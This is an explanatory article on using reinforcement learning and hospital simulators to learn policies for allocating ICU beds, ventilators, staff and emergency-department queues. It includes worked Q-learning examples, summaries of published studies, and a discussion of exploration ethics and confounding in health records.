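# Learning how clinical resources affect patient outcomes in simulation before real deployment

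## What is to be learned, and why not learn it on patients?

Clinical resources are the limited things that care depends on, such as beds, nurses' time, ventilators and donor organs. When they run short, someone has to decide which patients get them. An allocation policy is a rule for making that decision in every situation. Researchers look for better allocation policies with reinforcement learning, in which a computer program, the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical score for the result, and comes to favour the actions that score well. *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2025) dates the first studies to 2008 and describes rapid growth since 2017. The agent's early attempts are mostly bad, so it usually practises in a simulator, a computer model of patients, staff and resources that responds to the agent's actions.

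Suppose an intensive care unit has one free bed. A 74-year-old man with pneumonia is in the emergency department and needs more oxygen every hour. A 50-year-old woman has just come out of bowel surgery, and her blood pressure is falling. The doctor can admit the man, admit the woman, or hold the bed in case someone sicker arrives. Any patient not admitted waits somewhere with fewer nurses.

Doctors often face versions of this. *Triage of Patients Consulted for ICU Admission During Times of ICU-Bed Shortage* cites refusal rates between 24% and 57%, although most of the underlying studies did not separate patients refused for lack of a bed from those whom doctors judged too well or too ill to benefit. At one Tunisian unit, 128 of 260 patients faced a shortage of beds, and *Determinants and outcomes associated with decisions to deny intensive care unit admission* reports higher mortality among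 those the unit turned away for that reason. Much depends on individual judgment. The ten units in *Influence of ICU-bed availability on ICU admission decisions* all used published guidance, but none had a standardised triage protocol.

### What counts as a better policy

Waiting time, bed occupancy and throughput are operational outcomes. Death and recovery are clinical outcomes. A policy can improve the first sort without anyone knowing what it did to the second, and many studies measure only the first. The inpatient studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed mainly aimed to shorten the time patients spend waiting for a ward or staying in hospital. In cancer care, the allocation studies listed in *A systematic review of simulation methods applied to cancer care services* report such things as waits, idle time and the use of staff. *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource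 allocation in a pediatric echo lab* (2025) judged its policies, for a laboratory that scans children's hearts, by waiting time and by a penalty for work after the five o'clock closing time. (The learned policy matched one of the hand-written rules and ran up a larger penalty after closing.)

In *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated an intensive care unit and raised the number of staffed beds from 12 to 32. The share of patients admitted rose from 66% to 100%, and the wait for a bed fell from about 44 hours to about a quarter of an hour. They state that they do not estimate how delayed care alters survival, so their results can't show how many more patients would have lived. It would be surprising if a 44-hour wait for intensive care did no harm, but the size of that harm has to be estimated from another source.

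Some operational targets can conflict with patients' interests. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) points out that an agent scored on length of stay can do well by discharging patients too early.

### Reinforcement learning at one bed

Reinforcement learning requires the decision in a standard form, the Markov decision process. The *state* is what the agent observes when it must choose: the free beds, the condition of the two patients, the hour, the discharges due by morning. The *action* is to admit the man, admit the woman or hold the bed. The state then changes, partly by chance, as one patient rallies or another ambulance arrives. The agent receives a *reward*, a number meant to stand for good outcomes. A *policy* gives, for every state, an action or a probability for each action, and the agent seeks the policy that earns the largest total reward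 on average. Over a period of $T$ steps the total is

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_T,$$

where $R_1$ is the reward that follows the first action, $R_2$ the reward that follows the second, and so on. The factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that arrive later.

An agent learns to improve only what its reward measures, and people choose that reward. Allen and Monks (2020), in *Integrating Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks with Health System Simulations*, built a deliberately simple simulated hospital in which the agent adjusts the number of staffed beds. Its reward is minus the gap between the number of spare beds and a target, by default 5% of the patients present. The agent can therefore learn to keep the number of spare beds close to the target, but it learns nothing about which patients should get a bed, because the simulation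 doesn't model changes in their health.

One common way to learn, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step the agent moves the estimate a little towards what it has just seen:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here $r$ is the reward received, $s'$ is the state that followed, and $\alpha$ is the size of the adjustment. Suppose the reward is one point for every patient who leaves hospital alive this month, and the agent's estimate for admitting the man is 20 points. It admits him, he dies, so the reward is 0, and the best action in the new situation has a value of 18. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the new estimate is $0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 18 = 19.8$, a change of 1%. The small step is sensible because a single patient's course is largely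 luck, but the agent then needs a great many similar situations before its estimates are useful.

The agent also has to explore, which means trying actions that look inferior, or it will never discover that it underrated them. Under the widely used *epsilon-greedy* rule, it takes a random action with probability epsilon and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. Designers commonly start epsilon close to 1 and lower it during training. Random actions are no worse than the agent's "best" action at the start, because its estimates are still arbitrary. At our bed, though, an untrained agent would leave the bed empty about one time in three while two people deteriorate. A single training run in Allen and Monks's hospital lasts 365 simulated days, and the agent goes through many runs.

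### Why a hospital cannot let the agent explore

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, object that exploring potentially harmful actions would expose patients to risks that nobody could justify outside a formal trial. The exception for trials matters because randomised trials also assign care by chance, and medicine depends on them. A trial differs from an exploring agent in the conditions under which it uses chance.

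A trial needs real uncertainty about which option is better. *Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise* (London, Kane and Kimmelman, 2023) builds on Benjamin Freedman's 1987 account, which locates this uncertainty in the expert community. Individual doctors need not be undecided, as long as a reasonable minority of informed experts favours each option. Every participant then receives care that some competent doctors would have recommended anyway. If all the experts agree that one option is worse, investigators may not assign anyone to it. Random exploration fails this test because it includes actions that no doctor would defend, such as the empty bed.

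Allocating a bed fits the framework a little awkwardly, since giving it to one patient withholds it from another. The natural reading is that experts must disagree about allocation rules, such as whether to admit the sickest patient or the one most likely to benefit. A trial could compare two such rules, but that is far narrower than letting an agent search through every possible rule, good and bad.

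Experiments on patients also require consent, which patients in intensive care often cannot give. In the US, eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* allows an ethics board to approve a study without consent if, among other requirements, the patients are in a life-threatening situation and the available treatments are unproven. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) also requires consultation with the communities concerned, public disclosure before and after the study, and an independent committee to monitor the data. A separate waiver covers research of minimal risk, which UNMC's *Waiver or alteration of informed consent and HIPAA authorization* defines as risk no greater than that of daily life or a routine examination. Denying patients an intensive care bed at random exceeds that risk, so this waiver would not apply.

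Trials also have a monitoring committee that reviews the results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping early if one group is plainly doing worse. Epsilon-greedy exploration has no such safeguard, so the agent keeps trying the inferior action at whatever rate its designers set.

Learning during real use is acceptable when a wrong action does little harm. In the summer of 2020, Greece used a learning algorithm to decide which travellers to test for COVID-19 across 40 border crossings, which Wu and colleagues single out as a rare large-scale use in practice. Testing the wrong traveller does little harm, but giving a patient the wrong treatment can do a lot. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) observes that reinforcement learning works well where experiments are easy, as in chess, where a program can play a million simulated opponents. Engineers who wanted to learn whom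 to treat with statins this way would have to give the drugs to some patients at random, withhold them from others and wait for the outcomes.

### Learning from records, and where it runs out

Hospitals already hold records of millions of past decisions, so an agent might learn from those without treating patients. Most medical work uses this approach, called offline reinforcement learning. Researchers then judge the result by off-policy evaluation, which estimates from similar records how the new policy would have performed. Frost and colleagues found that 45 of 50 such healthcare studies published between 2016 and 2026 relied on past records alone. Two used a simulator, and three reached a prospective trial in people.

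Clinical records hold little evidence about actions clinicians rarely took, yet a new policy is interesting mainly where it departs from usual practice. Zhao notes that a learned policy may recommend rare actions exactly where the data support it least. Small samples can also mislead by chance. If a treatment has a true survival rate of 50% and doctors try it on three patients, all three will survive one time in eight, and the records will then show a survival rate of 100%. An agent searching for high scores will find such flukes. *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* (2021) describes how this problem undermined GYMIC, a sepsis simulator trained on intensive care records. Some treatments had occurred only a few times in the data, always with a good outcome, and in the simulator they became certain cures. Evidence about common actions can mislead too, notably through confounding by severity.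 Sicker patients get more care, so care can appear to cause harm.

*Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions* recommends one remedy, which is for the policy to abstain wherever past practice offers no support. That seems right as a precaution, but it gives up much of the chance to find better decisions than those made in the past, which was the point of the search.

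Evaluation from records can also fail in ways that the records alone don't reveal. Frost and colleagues could measure this failure because they ran each learned policy on 30 virtual patients in a diabetes simulator. When they grouped the training data into blocks of two or four hours (four is a common choice in the field), evaluation from those data predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved in the simulator. There, the agents performed the same as or worse than the policy that had generated the data.

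A hospital should not use a policy until someone has shown it to be safe, but it is hard to show that a policy is safe without using it. *EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick) calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem". A simulator can avoid this problem because the agent can explore in it and researchers can observe how the finished policy performs.

### Kinds of simulator

To train an agent, a simulator must produce realistic patients, predict how the outcome would differ between actions, and score the result. *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* excludes programs that only generate synthetic medical histories because they cannot show how a patient would have responded to a different decision. Four designs are common, and builders often combine them.

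**Discrete-event simulation** treats the hospital as a system of queues. *A systematic review of the prediction of hospital length of stay* lists its parts as entities (patients), activities (such as waiting and treatment) and an overall state, such as the number of free beds, which changes only at separate moments called events. The clock jumps from one event to the next, so if a patient arrives at 02:00 and the next event is a discharge at 02:50, the program computes nothing in between. The method suits questions about capacity. In its plain form, it represents a patient as little more than an arrival time and a length of stay, so it models how beds affect the queue but not how they affect patient outcomes.

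**Agent-based simulation** represents each patient, nurse or doctor as a separate unit with its own rules of behaviour. "Agent" here means a simulated person, not the program that is learning. Congestion arises from what the individuals do, as when a nurse called to one bedside is late for another. *Investigation toward the economic feasibility of personalized medicine for healthcare service providers* describes a model by Lazebnik that combines such a simulation with deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, to propose how to allocate staff and other resources. The added detail requires more behavioural rules, each of which has to be justified.

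**State-transition models**, or Markov models, place each patient in one of a few states and assign a probability to every move between them. The version that Li and colleagues used for comparison has five states: no organ support, support for one organ, support for two, discharge alive, and death. The calculation is quick and anyone can inspect the assumptions. But the model's next state depends only on the present one, while what happens to real patients can also depend on their history. Li and colleagues matched 404 pairs of patients on support for one organ. In each pair, one patient had just deteriorated into that state and the other had just improved into it. The patients who had deteriorated were about 6.7 percentage points less likely to be off support within 24 hours, though the margin of error was wide. The Markov model predicted no difference, and neither did a semi-Markov model,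 which also tracks how long a patient has been in the current state.

**A learned patient world model** replaces the hand-drawn states with a neural network trained on health records. Li and colleagues trained theirs on records from one Boston hospital, with 64 clinical variables and 25 types of event. Given a patient's history, the network assigns probabilities to what comes next. The program draws one possibility at random, adds it to the history and repeats the process to generate possible futures. A discrete-event simulation then makes these patients compete for beds and staff. The network predicted a gap of 6.4 points for the matched pairs, close to the real one. It was no better than the simpler models at predicting how many patients would be in each state from hour to hour, and it started patients on breathing support too often (44% of them within 14 days, against 30% in reality).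 It also learned which events tended to follow others under past care, which is not the same as learning how a bed affects a patient. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents a learned treatment simulator called MedGym, similarly warns that the simulator may inherit the biases and omissions of its source data and that a good score in it is not evidence of clinical effectiveness.

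Trial and error in simulation spares patients the agent's early mistakes. This leaves open whether exploration in simulation is harmless, how closely the simulator must match reality for a policy to work as well on a real ward, and what evidence a hospital would still need before letting a policy assign beds.

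## How does an agent learn to allocate care in a simulated hospital?

One bed and two days are enough to show how an agent's estimates come to favour the better choice.

### One bed over two days

A simulated unit has one free bed, and patient A is waiting for it today. Admitting A raises A's chance of survival by 0.10 and occupies the bed through tomorrow. A sicker patient, B, has a 0.5 probability of arriving tomorrow, and the bed would raise B's chance of survival by 0.30. If the unit holds the bed for B, A goes to an ordinary ward and stays there, even if B doesn't arrive and the bed is left empty.

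Let the reward be the gain in the chance of survival. Admitting A earns 0.10. Holding the bed earns 0.30 half the time and nothing otherwise, so it is worth

$$0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.15.$$

Over 100 such pairs of days, a unit that always admits whoever is waiting therefore saves about 10 lives, while a unit that holds the bed saves about 15.

The agent is not given these numbers. It keeps three estimates, all starting at zero, for admitting A today, holding the bed today and admitting B tomorrow. After each simulated pair of days, it applies the Q-learning rule given earlier. Here $\gamma = 1$ and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.5, which is larger than a designer would normally choose but makes the changes in the estimates easy to follow.

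| Run | Today | Tomorrow | Admit A | Hold | Admit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hold | B arrives and gets the bed | 0 | 0 | 0.150 |
| 2 | Admit A | Bed is full | 0.050 | 0 | 0.150 |
| 3 | Hold | B arrives and gets the bed | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.225 |
| 4 | Admit A | Bed is full | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.225 |
| 5 | Hold | Nobody arrives | 0.075 | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| 6 | Hold | B arrives and gets the bed | 0.075 | 0.131 | 0.263 |

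In run 1, holding the bed earns no reward, and the estimate for admitting B is still zero, so the estimate for holding stays at zero. The agent learns only that admitting B earns a reward. By run 3 the estimate for admitting B is positive, so the estimate for holding rises to $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times (0 + 0.150) = 0.075$. In this way, Q-learning can credit an action even when its benefit appears a day later.

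The table also shows why the agent has to explore. After run 2, the estimate is 0.05 for admitting A and 0 for holding the bed. An agent that always took the action with the higher estimate would admit A in every later run, so its estimate for holding would stay at 0. Runs 3 and 6 are exploratory because the agent holds the bed even though admitting A has the higher estimate.

With enough runs, the estimates for admitting A and B settle at 0.10 and 0.30. The estimate for holding keeps fluctuating because B arrives by chance. At a step size of 0.5, a single day without B cuts it from 0.15 to 0.075, and the agent switches to admitting A, the worse action. At a step size of 0.1, it takes four such days in a row to push the estimate below 0.10. Learning would take far longer if the simulator's only output were whether each patient lived or died, because the two actions differ by 0.05 lives on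 average and chance variation would obscure that difference for hundreds or thousands of runs.

Holding the bed is right only if B's chance of arriving is above one in three and the bed helps B as much as the simulator assumes. If the true gain were 0.15, holding the bed would be worth 0.075, and the agent would have learned to leave beds empty when filling them would help patients more.

The best policy is to hold the bed unless today's patient would gain more than 0.15, and anyone who knew the numbers could have written that rule by hand. The learned policy beats "always admit" and ties with this rule. How impressive a learned policy looks therefore depends a good deal on which rule the researchers compare it with.

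### From a table to a network

A table of estimates works for three situations but not for a hospital, where the same combination of patients may never occur twice. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes a description of the state and returns an estimate for each action. Training adjusts the network to shrink the gap between its estimate and the target, which is still the reward plus the value of the best next action. Similar situations then get similar estimates, so the agent can act sensibly in a state it hasn't seen. Most versions also store past steps and train on random samples of them, so that one unusual week doesn't dominate the training.

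The target uses the highest of several estimates, which is often too high by chance, and the error then passes back to earlier decisions. Double Q-learning reduces this error by using one network to select the best next action and a second, slower-changing network to estimate that action's value. Allen and Monks supply several variants of this kind for their simulated hospital, including one that most often replays the steps where the network's error was largest.

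A separate problem is the large number of possible actions. If each of 40 patients either receives a resource or doesn't, there are $2^{40}$ possible allocations, or about 1.1 trillion, and a standard deep Q-network needs an output for each.

### Rationing ventilators

Li, Mao and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem for ventilators in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources*. They are a different team from the one that built the patient world model. Doctors have already decided that every patient in the study needs a ventilator, and the agent decides each day who gets one when there are too few.

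For each bed, the state records the patient's condition and whether they are already on a ventilator. The condition comes from 38 features, such as vital signs, organ function and other illnesses. The state also holds running totals of how many Black, White, Hispanic and Asian patients have needed a ventilator and how many have received one.

In each action, the agent decides for every bed whether the patient gets a ventilator. It can't assign more ventilators than the hospital has, and a patient who has one keeps it until recovery or death. US states disagree about this last rule. New York's protocol has an explicit mechanism for withdrawing a ventilator to give it to someone else, while Maryland's has none.

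Li, Mao and colleagues judged the course of an illness on a ventilator too complex to model, so their simulator replays the recorded courses of real patients. A patient who gets a ventilator follows his or her own record, day by day, to discharge or death, while a patient who doesn't get one dies at once in the simulation. About 12 new patients arrive each simulated day, drawn at random from the training records, so the agent meets the same patients in many different combinations.

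The reward adds three parts:

$$R = (\text{survivors} - \text{deaths}) - 0.1 \times (\text{ventilators in use}) - 1000 \times D.$$

The last term penalises unequal allocation. If $p_k$ is group $k$'s share of the patients who have needed a ventilator so far, and $q_k$ is its share of those who have received one, then

$$D = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, and it is zero when the shares match. Suppose 15% of the patients who needed a ventilator were Black but only 13% of those who received one were. With everyone else counted as a single group, $D$ is about 0.0017 and the penalty is 1.7 points a day, nearly as large as the 2-point difference between a survival and a death. The team chose the weight of 1000 by trial. Raising the weight up to that value made allocation more equal without reducing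 survival, but raising it further reduced survival.

To avoid listing every combination, the network gives each patient $i$ two values, one for receiving a ventilator and one for not receiving it. The value of a whole allocation is the sum:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} T(s)_{i,a_i},$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ gets a ventilator and 0 if not. The best allocation is then easy to find. The agent leaves ventilators with the patients who have them, works out for each new patient how much the value rises with a ventilator, and gives the free ones to the patients with the largest rises. If three new patients have rises of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and two ventilators are free, the first two get them.

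The network is a transformer, the design behind large language models, and it processes all the patients together. A patient's two values can therefore depend on who else is in the unit, although the final step is only a ranking. The sum can't exactly represent effects that depend on a combination of choices, such as the fairness penalty. Li, Mao and colleagues have no mathematical bound on this error, but they compared their network with a standard one in small simulated units. With up to 12 places, the two saved almost the same share of patients. With 16, the transformer saved more (85% against 80%). With 20, the standard network had over a billion parameters and was too large for the team's graphics processor.

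### Survival and fairness against the state protocols

Li, Mao and colleagues used data from 11,773 intensive care admissions between March 2020 and January 2023. In the version published in 2025, they identify the source as Northwestern Medicine, a hospital system in Illinois. They trained the agent on the earlier admissions and tested it on 5,271 later ones, comparing it with a lottery and with protocols drawn up by US states. New York's protocol ranks patients by SOFA, a score of how badly their organs are failing. The "multiprinciple" protocol of Maryland and Pennsylvania also gives lower priority to patients with severe long-term illness and breaks ties in favour of younger patients.

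The results below are for 40 ventilators, a little under half the number needed on the busiest day. Survival is scaled so that 0% is the result with no ventilators and 100% is the result with enough for everyone. The other columns give the percentage of requests that the policy granted.

| Policy | Survival | All requests | Black | White | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 75.2 | 75.6 | 75.7 | 75.7 | 76.1 | 75.0 |
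| SOFA | 80.9 | 77.9 | 73.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 75.1 |
| Multiprinciple | 82.0 | 78.3 | 74.3 | 78.8 | 82.0 | 77.9 |
| Learned, no fairness penalty | 84.8 | 81.8 | 72.5 | 84.5 | 81.7 | 78.0 |
| Learned, with fairness penalty | 85.4 | 81.9 | 80.0 | 82.8 | 81.3 | 80.0 |

About a quarter of the patients in the full dataset died even though they had a ventilator. If the same was true of the test patients, these percentages would correspond to about 570 deaths from the shortage itself over 15 months under the learned policy with the fairness penalty, 710 under the multiprinciple protocol and 750 under SOFA.

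Part of the gain probably comes from faster turnover. Every policy has the same 40 ventilators, but the learned policies grant about 82% of requests and the state protocols about 78%. This is possible only if ventilators come free sooner, so the agent must favour patients who need them for less time. Length of use, which a SOFA score doesn't include, also decides the one-bed example, where admitting A means other patients can't use the bed until A leaves.

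Without the fairness penalty, the agent saves more patients than the state protocols but treats groups less equally. It grants 84.5% of ventilator requests for White patients and 72.5% for Black patients, a wider gap than under either protocol. Ventilator turnover may explain some of the gap, since White patients in the data needed a ventilator for 4.3 days on average and Black patients for 5.9. It can't explain all of it, because Hispanic patients needed one the longest (6.5 days) and still received one 81.7% of the time.

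The penalty narrows the gap between Black and White patients from 12 points to 3, and survival rises slightly. The rise in survival is odd, because an agent that had already found the best policy for survival could not do better when given a second goal. Most likely, training without the penalty either did not reach the best policy or found one that suited the training patients better than the later ones.

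The team's other experiments suggest where the improvement comes from. An agent that scores each patient separately reaches 83.4%, about 1.4 points above the multiprinciple protocol. Considering all patients together, with the fairness penalty, adds another two points. An agent with no reward for survival reaches 76.0%, close to the lottery. An agent trained only on the first three months of the pandemic still reaches 83.7%, which is important because a hospital in a new emergency would have little data.

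### What if a refused patient survives?

All of these figures are based on the assumption that a patient who needs a ventilator and doesn't get one dies. Li, Mao and colleagues took this assumption from earlier clinical work and say it may be too pessimistic. They had little basis for a different assumption, because they treat the records as coming from a time when supply was ample and every patient had a ventilator. No record therefore shows what happens to a patient who goes without one.

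In an appendix they replace certain death with a probability and lower it in steps. The learned policy stays ahead throughout, but its lead over the multiprinciple protocol shrinks:

| Chance of death without a ventilator | Multiprinciple | Learned, with fairness penalty | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 88.4 | 90.5 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 90.9 | 92.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 96.1 | 96.4 | 0.2 |

The figures in the first row differ from those in the earlier table, even though the assumption about death is the same. They almost match the results of a separate experiment in which the hospital may reassign every ventilator each day, so the appendix probably uses daily reassignment too.

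It makes sense that the lead shrinks, because the choice of patient matters less when most people survive without a ventilator. But the test covers only part of the problem, since it gives every patient the same chance of dying without one. Suppose patient C has a 90% chance of survival with a ventilator and 80% without, while patient D has 60% with and 10% without. The ventilator adds 10 percentage points to C's chances and 50 to D's, so D should get it if the aim is to save lives. An agent trained on the assumption that both die without it credits the ventilator with 90 points for C and 60 for D, so it prefers C. Lowering the assumed chance of death equally for both patients reduces both figures by the same amount, so the agent still prefers C. To choose correctly, it needs to estimate each patient's chance of survival without a ventilator.

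### Staff and budgets

Other agents allocate money and staff across a whole hospital. In *Data-driven hospitals staff and resources allocation using agent-based simulation*, Lazebnik (2023) trained one in simulation on a wide range of synthetic hospitals based on real data. Training on many hospitals should make a policy less dependent on the peculiarities of any one.

Lazebnik reports better treatment success and cost-effectiveness than earlier allocation algorithms. Sun, Tierney and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal patient allocation for echocardiographic assessments*, put the gain at 4.24% (± 1.3%) in the average treatment success score of the dataset's four hospitals over a year. Lazebnik also finds that treatment success follows a quadratic curve in both the hospital's initial budget and its later funding, so an extra euro improves treatment success more at some levels of funding than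 at others. The curve describes only the range of budgets in the simulation. Every quadratic changes direction somewhere, so the curve's shape alone isn't evidence that patients start to do worse (or suddenly much better) beyond a certain budget.

The paper lists "sim-to-real transfer" among its keywords. In robotics, the phrase usually means that a policy trained in simulation goes on to control a real machine. The evidence for transfer here is that the training hospitals drew on real data and that the agent scored well on four hospitals from the dataset. This is a reason to expect some transfer, but results from a hospital that had followed the policy would be stronger evidence.

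### When simple rules do as well

Sun and colleagues study the children's heart-scanning laboratory mentioned earlier. Each scan needs a room and a sonographer, the person who operates the scanner. Only one of the seven rooms and four of the six sonographers can also handle fetal scans. Every simulated minute, the agent receives 13 numbers, such as how many patients are waiting and how many rooms are free, and chooses among up to 729 assignments. It receives a penalty for each minute a patient waits, a larger one if a suitable room and sonographer are idle, and still larger ones for work that continues after 5 p.m. and after 7 p.m.

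Sun and colleagues compared the agent with several hand-written rules. Their main benchmark was a simple one: serve patients who came on time, then those who came late, then those who came early, and within each group take whoever has waited longest. Even after 30,000 simulated days of training, the agent only matched this rule. On more than 80% of days, all of the agent's decisions were the same as the rule's.

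Where they differed, the agent tended to hold resources back. In the busiest hours, it avoided serving late patients so that rooms would be free for people who arrived on time. This resembles holding the bed for patient B, but here it brought no overall benefit. At eight in the morning, the agent sometimes left an early patient waiting even though serving that patient would hardly have affected anyone else. It did this because the reward doesn't penalize early patients' waiting during the day.

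The discount factor helps explain the overruns after closing time. Sun and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99 per minute. Over the 300 minutes from noon to five o'clock, this shrinks a penalty to about 5% of its size ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$), so the agent had little incentive at noon to plan for the evening.

The simple rules did better than the agent whether rooms and staff were plentiful or scarce. When they were plentiful, the simple rules left nobody waiting, while the agent made occasional mistakes. When Sun and colleagues cut the laboratory to four rooms and three sonographers, the simple rules still gave the shortest waits. The agent came second, ahead of rules that reserve a room and a sonographer for fetal scans. Scarcity also made learning harder, although one might expect learning to help most when resources are scarce, and the agent's results swung widely throughout training.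 All these results come from a single training run, so the agent might do somewhat better or worse in another.

The simulator was still useful. The simple rules produced clearly shorter waits than reserving rooms and sonographers in advance, which is the policy closest to the laboratory's own practice. The study's largest improvement therefore came from comparing hand-written rules in the simulator, and reinforcement learning added nothing to it.

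### Learning which rule to use

In *A Discrete Event Simulation and Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Queue Management*, Zattoni (2026) gave the agent a different task, managing queues in a simulation of the emergency department of a large hospital in Bologna. Every 15 simulated minutes, the agent picks one of 36 ways to sort the queues for doctors and tests. For example, one puts the sickest patients first, and another prioritizes patients who have already seen a doctor. Others use a separate model's predictions of who is about to go home. The agent learns when to switch between simple rules rather than replacing them.

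Zattoni used actor-critic methods, which train two networks. The actor assigns a probability to each action, and the critic estimates how well things usually go from the current state. Training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic's estimate and less likely if it turns out worse. Unlike Q-learning, these methods need no separate rule for exploration, because the actor chooses actions at random according to its probabilities.

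The comparison is with an imitation of the department's current practice, in which a patient's priority starts at a level set by severity and rises with time spent waiting. Zattoni trained agents by two methods, A2C and PPO, on 60 days of records and tested them on two later weeks. (These are the weeks Zattoni had also used to tune the simulator.)

| | Current practice (simulated) | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
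| Mean stay, minutes | 397.8 | 365.8 | 368.1 |
| Mean wait for first doctor, minutes | 90.4 | 119.9 | 114.3 |
| Median wait for first doctor, minutes | 65.3 | 58.5 | 50.1 |
| The same mean wait, second-mildest group | 122.9 | 194.4 | 197.8 |
| Patients discharged | 2,288 | 2,291 | 2,292 |

Stays became about 8% shorter, although the department discharged almost the same number of patients. By Little's law, the average number of people in a system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average stay, so at the same arrival rate, shorter stays mean fewer patients present at once. With about 163 arrivals a day and an average stay of 0.276 days, the department holds 45 patients at once. Under the A2C agents, it holds about 41. The benefit was greatest at the busiest times. On the worst day, the peak fell from 84 patients to about 76.

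The agents achieved this largely by finishing care for patients already in treatment before starting on new ones. Most patients then see a doctor sooner, which lowers the median wait, but a minority wait much longer, which raises the mean. Patients in the second-mildest of the five severity groups wait on average more than an hour longer for a first assessment. Zattoni regards the clinical risk as moderate because staff re-examine waiting patients, but the simulation can't measure that risk because it doesn't model patients who deteriorate in the queue. Whether the new policy is better depends on how one weighs a shorter stay for most patients against a longer first wait for some.

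It is also unclear how much of the gain required a learning agent. One of the actions the best A2C agent chose most often was "patients who have already seen a doctor first, longest stay first", a rule that staff could follow without an agent. Zattoni compares the agents with current practice, but not with this rule applied all day, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from switching between rules and how much from finding a better rule.

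Researchers are also trying to divide the work among several agents, as in *Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Coordination for Hospital Patient Flow Optimization* (2026). One study it cites did this for traffic signals in a large road network. Dividing the work leaves each agent with only a few actions to choose from, but the agents have to coordinate because a ward that fills its beds efficiently can still block the emergency department.

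Learning has the best chance of beating a simple rule when the right choice depends on many details of the patients and on how long each will occupy the resource. This was true in the ventilator study, where the agent beat every protocol the team tried, provided the assumption about refused patients is roughly right. In the heart laboratory, patients differ mainly in when they arrive and which room they need, and a rule that serves whoever has waited longest already accounts for most of what matters. Sun and colleagues note that simple rules have also proved hard to beat in inventory management. A fair test therefore compares the agent with the best short rule that people can write, as well as with the rule the hospital uses. If the agent and the short rule perform equally well, the hospital should prefer the short rule, because staff can check it and notice when it stops making sense.

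## How does the simulator know what a bed or a nurse does for a patient?

The people who build the simulator have to supply that knowledge. A simulator that scores a policy by survival contains an outcome model, the part that says how a patient fares with or without a given resource. For a patient with characteristics $x$, the benefit of a bed is

$$g(x) = S_1(x) - S_0(x),$$

where $S_1$ is the chance of survival if the patient gets the bed and $S_0$ is the same patient's chance without it. In the one-bed example, the agent's estimate for admitting patient B settled at 0.30 because 0.30 was the value of $g$ in the program. A million more runs would bring the estimate closer to 0.30. If the bed really raises B's chances by only 0.15, those runs bring the agent no closer to finding out, because no real patient takes part in them.

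Exploration can still turn up policies that nobody had thought of. Even when every patient's benefit from a bed is specified, it is hard to work out by hand how many beds a unit should keep free on a Friday night, and an agent may find a good answer. A chess program likewise finds new openings without learning anything new about the rules. Unlike the rules of chess, though, the outcome model is only an estimate, so exploration finds policies that are good under that estimate and produces no new medical evidence about what a bed does.

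Hospital records are the obvious source of the estimate, but each record shows only one outcome, with the bed or without it, and a doctor decided whether the patient got the bed.

### Why raw records teach an agent to refuse beds

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive, 400 severely ill and 600 mildly ill. Intensive care cuts the risk of death from 40% to 30% for the severely ill and from 5% to 4% for the mildly ill. Doctors admit 80% of the severely ill and 10% of the mildly ill to intensive care.

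| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, intensive care | 320 | 96 | 30% |
| Severe, ward | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| Mild, intensive care | 60 | 2.4 | 4% |
| Mild, ward | 540 | 27 | 5% |
| Everyone in intensive care | 380 | 98.4 | 25.9% |
| Everyone on the ward | 620 | 59 | 9.5% |

Intensive care helps both groups, yet its patients die at almost three times the rate of ward patients. This is confounding by severity, because 84% of intensive care patients are severely ill, compared with 13% of ward patients.

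If a simulator is built with the two raw rates, every simulated admission lowers the patient's chance of survival by 16 percentage points, so the agent will learn to admit no one. The simulator will then predict 95 deaths per 1,000 patients, which looks like a large improvement on the 157 under the doctors' policy. If a real hospital followed the agent's policy, 190 per 1,000 would die.

If the records show who is severely ill, the builder can compare patients of the same severity and recover the true benefits of intensive care, 10 points for severe patients and 1 point for mild ones. Real records rarely show this so clearly. Suppose they contain only a risk score, which is high for 75% of severe patients and 25% of mild ones, while the doctors at the bedside can tell the two groups apart perfectly. Among patients with high scores, 28.5% die in intensive care and 15.8% on the ward. Among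 those with low scores, the figures are 20.6% and 6.6%. Averaged over all patients, intensive care still seems to raise the risk of death by 13 points, when it actually lowers it by 4.6. Adjusting for the score has corrected only about a seventh of the error.

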